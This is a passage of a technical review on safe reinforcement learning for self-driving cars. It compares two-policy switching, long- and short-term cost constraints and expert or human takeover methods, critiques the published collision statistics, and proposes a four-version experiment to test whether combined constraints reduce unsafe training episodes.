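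Brain-SAD's selection rule sets no minimum time between switches. The running signals smooth out isolated jumps, but they do not prevent repeated switching near the threshold. With the values from the example above, a danger score that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 eventually makes the gate change policies at every step, or ten times a second. Two separate thresholds would prevent this. For example, the emergency policy could take over when the gate's output falls below 0.4 and return control only when the output rises above 0.6.

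A dwell time should delay only the return to ordinary driving, because delaying the switch to the emergency policy would make missed dangers more likely. Delaying the return can also be risky. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for 1.5 seconds after a false alarm loses 9 m/s, which may cause a rear-end collision. The 2013 paper found that standard dwell-time methods did not preserve its controller's safety guarantee. It suggests mixing some of the safety controller's action into ordinary driving as the car approaches the boundary, to make the switch less abrupt.

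### Two policies with different experience

In Brain-SAD, each policy's critics learn only from the steps at which the gate selected that policy. The emergency policy therefore trains on situations the gate classified as dangerous, including false alarms from early in training, but not on dangers the gate missed. It may also get less new experience as the ordinary policy improves. In a test with six consecutive junctions, Rong and colleagues observed the system shift from the emergency policy to the ordinary one as it learned to handle risky situations as normal driving. If a rare emergency then occurs, the emergency policy may be responding to driving behaviour that has changed since it last had much training.

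The critics also make a systematic error at the handover. The ordinary policy's critic values the next state as if the ordinary policy will keep driving, even when the gate is about to switch. Suppose entering a junction quickly leads to a state worth 10 points under the ordinary policy but only 4 under the emergency policy. If the gate switches there, the correct value is 4, but the critic's update uses 10, which pushes the ordinary policy towards entering quickly. Kalweit and colleagues avoid a similar error by leaving blocked actions out of the value update. With two policies, the update would have to use the value of whichever policy the gate selects next.

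The return to ordinary driving can be difficult too. The emergency policy might leave the car stationary in the middle of a junction, where the ordinary policy has rarely had to start. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) proposes waiting until the risk has been acceptable for a set time before switching back, which prevents chattering and gives the ordinary policy a better starting state. But waiting does not help if the car stays in the junction. Starting some training episodes from states in which the emergency policy has just finished would give the ordinary policy practice at this, but would also require more training in dangerous places.

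## Do two constraints reduce unsafe training episodes?

Two simulator studies compare driving policies trained under both long-term and short-term limits with policies trained under only one. Hu and colleagues report lower costs with both limits, but they don't count unsafe episodes or test the short-term limit alone. Rong and colleagues give enough detail to work out the number of collisions during training. Their two-policy system had slightly fewer collisions than the better single policy, but chance could easily produce that difference.

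### What to count

A fair comparison of unsafe training episodes gives every method the same number of simulation steps. When crashes end episodes early, a method that crashes more often goes through more episodes in the same number of steps. The trained policies should also drive about equally well, because otherwise a policy that never moves the car would rank best.

A study should report unsafe drives both after equal amounts of training and at equal arrival rates, because the two comparisons can favour different learners. Suppose a cautious learner is unsafe in 4 per cent of its drives and needs 10,000 drives to reach an arrival rate of 80 per cent, while a quicker learner is unsafe in 6 per cent but needs only 3,000 drives. After 3,000 drives each, the cautious learner has had 120 unsafe drives and the quicker one 180. By the time the cautious learner also reaches 80 per cent, it has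 had 400.

Cost per test drive cannot replace this count because it measures only the finished policy, as do the collision rates with Tomashevskiy's shield. The share of rule-safe states does cover training, but it doesn't show whether the violations were spread over many drives or concentrated in a few.

### Evidence from MetaDrive

Hu and colleagues trained their long and short-term constraints (LSTC) method for 10 million steps on 20 randomly generated road maps and tested it on 20 new ones. The roads had three lanes and 12 other vehicles per kilometre of lane, which moved at an average of 30 km/h. Each section of road had an 80 per cent chance of containing an accident. The test consisted of ten groups of 20 drives, with a random map for each drive. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the ten groups.

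| Method | Kind of limit | Arrival rate | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 15.25 ± 6.11 |
| PPO with a multiplier | long-horizon | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 2.56 ± 0.89 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | long-horizon | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 1.57 ± 1.06 |
| TD3 with a multiplier | long-horizon | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 9.23 ± 4.88 |
| Feasible actor-critic | future cost from each state | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 3.29 ± 0.50 |
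| Exact penalty optimization | the same, with a fixed penalty weight | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 4.29 ± 0.71 |
| Safety layer | correction of each action | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 12.91 ± 1.10 |
| Recovery RL | second policy near danger | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 14.18 ± 1.92 |
| LSTC | both | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 1.31 ± 1.02 |

TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm that reuses stored experience.

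LSTC had the highest arrival rate and the lowest cost. Its cost was 1.25 lower than that of PPO with a multiplier (standard error about 0.43), so the choice of test drives is unlikely to explain the difference. Its cost was only 0.26 lower than that of TRPO with a multiplier (standard error 0.47), so the test does not show that LSTC is safer per drive. But TRPO's car reached its destination on only 27 per cent of drives, and a car that stalls or leaves the road early has less opportunity to hit anything. Dividing cost by arrival rate gives a cost per completed journey of about 1.4 for LSTC, 4.1 for PPO with a multiplier and 5.8 for TRPO with one.

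These standard errors reflect only variation between test drives. Reinforcement learning can produce very different policies from different random starting networks, and Hu and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each method. If they trained each one once, a lucky run could account for part of LSTC's lead.

The five methods from TD3 to Recovery RL come from SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit for comparing safe driving methods. Their arrival rates vary less between groups of drives than chance would predict. If a policy arrives on 73 per cent of drives, the arrival rates for groups of 20 drives should have a standard deviation of about 0.10, but the table gives 0.04 or 0.05. The figures for these methods may come from a different test procedure with more drives per group, which would make the comparison with LSTC less direct.

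A mean cost of 1.31 also means many violations. Leaving the lane ends the drive, and 91 per cent of drives arrived, so lane departures can account for at most 0.09 of the cost. Collisions account for the rest. Hu and colleagues do not report how many test drives included a collision. The average could come from a few long scrapes or from one or two brief contacts on every drive.

They also ran 50 drives with each of four methods in each of four difficult scenarios. Each cell below gives the arrival rate and the cost per drive.

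| Scenario | PPO | PPO with a multiplier | Exact penalty optimization | LSTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry ramp | 98% / 3.10 | 98% / 0.04 | 94% / 0.88 | 100% / 0.02 |
| Sharp left turn | 100% / 3.70 | 78% / 1.82 | 52% / 0.58 | 100% / 0.12 |
| Roundabout | 80% / 4.70 | 78% / 1.82 | 72% / 0.60 | 94% / 0.88 |
| Intersection | 86% / 1.32 | 92% / 1.82 | 86% / 0.46 | 100% / 0.64 |

Exact penalty optimization had lower costs than LSTC at roundabouts and intersections, but its car often left the lane to avoid other vehicles, which helps explain its lower arrival rates. According to Hu and colleagues, LSTC's car drove more cautiously and collided with other vehicles while waiting to give way. If so, caution can cause collisions when the simulated traffic doesn't respond well to a waiting car. LSTC's car arrived on all 50 intersection drives but accumulated 32 units of cost, so arrival is poor evidence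 of a safe drive. PPO with a multiplier has the same cost, 1.82, in three scenarios, which may be a copying error.

The evidence about training comes from curves of reward, arrival rate, cost per episode and the share of rule-safe states. LSTC's reward levelled off at about 350 and its cost quickly fell to a low level, while PPO's cost stayed above 10 per episode throughout training. Hu and colleagues report higher costs and lower arrival rates for the two single-multiplier methods they tested, PPO and TRPO, than for LSTC. LSTC therefore probably accumulated less cost over the same number of steps, and it produced a better final policy.

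This is encouraging, but it does not show that fewer training drives were unsafe, because shorter contacts would also lower the cost. LSTC also had a high share of rule-safe states, but its short-term penalty targets exactly that measure, and the other methods in the curves do not target it.

The comparison also lacks a version with only the short-term limit. Adding a long-horizon limit to PPO reduced the test cost from 15.25 to 2.56, and LSTC, which uses both limits, reached 1.31. These results don't show whether the short-term limit alone would have reached 1.31 or left the cost near 15. The safety layer and Recovery RL also intervene in individual situations, and had costs of 12.91 and 14.18, but they work too differently from LSTC's short-term penalty to show what it would achieve alone.

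### Collisions in the Brain-SAD training rounds

Rong and colleagues trained different versions of Brain-SAD, their system with an ordinary policy, an emergency policy and a gate that switches between them. In Scene A, the car turns left at a junction with two streams of traffic. In Scene B, it goes straight through a junction with three streams, and another vehicle suddenly turns in from the side.

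Each version trained in rounds of 150 episodes. An episode ended on success, after a collision or after 600 steps. The published success rate comes from episodes recorded during training, not from a separate test. It is the share of episodes that did not end in a collision, so it can include episodes that ran out of time. The results average three rounds, or 450 episodes, and the percentages convert exactly to the following collision counts.

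| Version | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 6 | 11 |
| Both policies, but the gate makes no predictions | 21 | 18 |
| Ordinary policy only | 10 | 12 |
| Ordinary policy only, without its cost limit | 15 | 29 |
| Emergency policy only | 21 | 30 |
| Emergency policy only, without its action limits | 60 | 81 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. When the full system, which uses both policies, is compared with the ordinary policy alone, this probability is about 45 per cent in Scene A and close to 100 per cent in Scene B. When it is compared with the emergency policy alone, the probability is about 0.5 per cent in Scene A and 0.4 per cent in Scene B. The full system therefore seems to lead to fewer collisions than the emergency policy alone, but the results do not show that it improves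 on the ordinary policy.

In all the scenes combined, the full system had 17 collisions in 900 episodes and the ordinary policy had 22. A study would need about 10,800 independent episodes per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.

The evidence for each limit separately is better. Removing the action limits from the emergency policy nearly tripled its collisions in both scenes, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the cost limit from the ordinary policy raised its collisions from 12 to 29 in Scene B, an increase that chance alone would produce about 1 per cent of the time. In Scene A, collisions rose from 10 to 15, which may be due to chance.

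Without predictions of what will happen next, the gate switches between the policies more or less at random, according to Rong and colleagues. In both scenes, the car then had more collisions than with the ordinary policy alone, so a second policy may do harm if the gate uses it at the wrong time.

Some details make the collision counts hard to trust. The emergency policy alone had exactly seven collisions in every round in Scene A and ten in every round in Scene B. Three independent rounds would agree this closely only about 1 per cent of the time in each scene, so the rounds may have shared random settings. Rong and colleagues do not say whether each round started with an untrained network, although their curves show learning within a round. Two collisions in 150 episodes is also surprisingly few for a policy that starts with no driving experience.

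Drives in Scene B differed in length, which complicates the comparison. They averaged 22.3 seconds with both policies and 29.8 seconds with the ordinary policy alone. If these averages cover all drives, there were about 3.9 collisions per hour with both policies and 3.2 with the ordinary policy alone. The vehicle that turns in suddenly also appears only in the 39th second, so most drives ended before this emergency could occur, unless the controlled car starts well after the simulation does.

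The single-policy tests cover only these two scenes. The full system crashed in 13 of 450 episodes in a third scene, where two vehicles turned in suddenly, and in 27 of 450 in a longer test with six consecutive junctions. An emergency policy should be most useful in such traffic, but Rong and colleagues report no results there for the ordinary policy alone.

### Takeover by an expert or a person

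Other researchers protect the learner more directly. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a trained expert policy to supervise every action the learner proposed in MetaDrive. The car carried out the action if the expert's own probability of choosing it was at least η. Otherwise, the expert took over and showed the learner what to do instead.

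The method combines an immediate limit with a long-horizon one. For the immediate limit, an expert checks each action and takes over when it is dangerous, which protects the car during training. For the long-horizon limit, a Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected number of takeover steps in an episode within a budget, which prepares the policy to drive without supervision. Without this budget, the learner could earn a high reward by proposing dangerous actions and letting the expert drive. Such a policy would look safe in training but could not drive by itself.

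Peng, Li and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training is at most

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where ε is the highest probability that the expert's own action leads to an unsafe state, and K is the size of the largest set of actions the expert accepts in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.1, K = 1 and ε = 0.001, it allows 11 unsafe steps. To reduce this to 0.1, the expert could make an unsafe choice only about once in 100,000 steps.

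The reported results show better safety than other methods in both training and testing. However, the expert must also learn to drive, and if it learned by trial and error, its crashes should count toward the training total, unless a manufacturer already had the expert policy for another purpose. The number of takeovers does not equal the number of dangerous situations, because the expert also takes over when the driving is inefficient.

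Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replace the expert policy with a person who has a steering wheel and pedals. The simulator gives the learner no reward. The learner instead raises the value of the person's actions relative to its own rejected ones, tries varied actions while the person leaves it in control, and pays a penalty for causing takeovers. The penalty applies only at the first step of a takeover and is

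1 − cos(angle between the learner's action and the person's)

When each action is a pair of steering and acceleration values, the penalty is 2 if the learner accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes. If both brake straight ahead, the penalty is zero, even if the learner brakes at a tenth of the necessary strength. The formula therefore doesn't penalize the important mistake of braking too weakly, although the learner can still discover it from the person's demonstration.

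Li, Peng and Zhou chose this mild penalty because people react late. By the time the person takes over, the learner may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction. In their tests, a fixed penalty of 1 produced worse results, and without any takeover penalty the learner came to depend on the person.

The person drove for about 8,300 of the 30,000 training steps. At ten steps a second, the whole training took 50 minutes, while the 10 million steps used by Hu and colleagues correspond to 278 hours. If the rates of violation were equal, the longer training would produce 333 times as many violations. A low total of violations under human takeover could therefore come from faster learning as well as from the person's protection. Both are benefits if the final policies are equally good, but a comparison at equal experience would separate the two effects.

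A person can also fail to react in time, and constant supervision is tiring and expensive. An action filter can intervene automatically if the designer has a reliable model of the traffic. In cruise control, the governor developed by Li, Li and colleagues prevented every violation during training without a takeover budget.

### Do simulated crashes matter?

Simulated crashes injure nobody, so a manufacturer that trains entirely in simulation may reasonably care only about the finished policy. Crashes can also be useful training data. Brain-SAD's gate learns to recognise danger from recorded collisions, and Guan and Li train their safety network on simulated failures. A constraint that prevents almost all crashes in training leaves these components with fewer examples to learn from. The designer could instead start more episodes in dangerous situations and accept the resulting crashes.

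Current research strengthens this objection. Hu and colleagues argue that danger during training is what limits the use of reinforcement learning in industry, but they trained their cars in simulators, as did Rong and colleagues. Two recent systems in Rong and colleagues' comparison, LS-Imagination and CarPlanner, learn partly from future trajectories that a predictive model generates, so the car does not have to drive them even in a simulator.

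But some learning happens in real vehicles. Hu and colleagues mention work by Alex Kendall and others in which a real car learned to drive in simple surroundings. A manufacturer might also train a policy in simulation and then let it keep learning on real roads to correct for errors in the simulated traffic. Every unsafe training episode on those roads could injure someone.

Even so, a modest reduction would not be enough on real roads. If a policy adapts over 10,000 drives, reducing the unsafe share from 4 to 2 per cent still leaves 200 unsafe drives. Penalties such as LSTC's act only after the car has driven dangerously, so a filter or a safety driver would have to provide the main protection by preventing violations. Penalties could still help during earlier training in simulation if they produce a policy that proposes fewer dangerous actions. In that case, the policy's safety when it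 leaves the simulator matters much more than the number of crashes during simulated training.

Counting violations in simulation is therefore most useful as preparation for real-world learning. The simulation should include the filter or supervisor that the real car would have, along with realistic delays and sensor errors. Otherwise, a low count may only mean that the simulator is easy.

### An experiment that could decide the question

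The experiment needs four versions of the same learner: one with neither limit, one with only the long-horizon limit, one with only the immediate limit, and one with both. All four should have the same networks, reward, maps and number of training steps. The researchers can switch a limit off by fixing its multiplier at zero and leaving the rest of the program unchanged. They should run the experiment once with a penalty as the immediate limit and once with an action filter.

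Each version must also get the same amount of tuning. The version with both constraints has more settings to adjust, so it can gain an advantage if the researchers keep tuning it until it works. Each version could be tested with the same number of combinations of settings, for example 50, on maps not used in the main experiment. If the results are meant to apply to learning on real roads, unsafe episodes during tuning count as well.

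For every version, an unsafe episode should mean one with a collision or road departure, regardless of what that version's constraints measure. The main results would be the number of unsafe episodes within a fixed number of training steps and the number before the policy first reaches a chosen arrival rate on unseen maps. Some runs may never reach that rate, and leaving them out would favour methods that often fail. The researchers should also record which vehicle caused each collision, since Hu and colleagues attribute some of LSTC's collisions to its waiting to give way.

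To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 2 per cent unsafe episodes, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experiment needs about 1,140 independent episodes per version. But episodes from the same training run are not independent, because every policy in the run develops from the previous one. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the number of episodes by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

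where m is the number of episodes in a run and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose ρ is 0.01, which means that the unsafe share varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. For runs of 2,500 episodes, the factor is 26, so each version needs about 29,600 episodes, or 12 training runs. Making each run four times as long would not help, because the experiment would still need 12 runs per version.

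The most important comparison is between training with both limits and training with the better single limit, at a similar final arrival rate. If using both doesn't lead to fewer unsafe episodes, the second limit doesn't make training safer, although it may still improve the finished policy. Showing that the limits' joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by a given amount would take about four times as many runs as showing an average effect of that size for one limit.

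At 600 steps per episode, a run of 2,500 episodes has 1.5 million steps, which is about when LSTC's reward levelled off. Excluding tuning, the 48 runs for the four versions would take 72 million steps, only about seven times as many as a single training run by Hu and colleagues.
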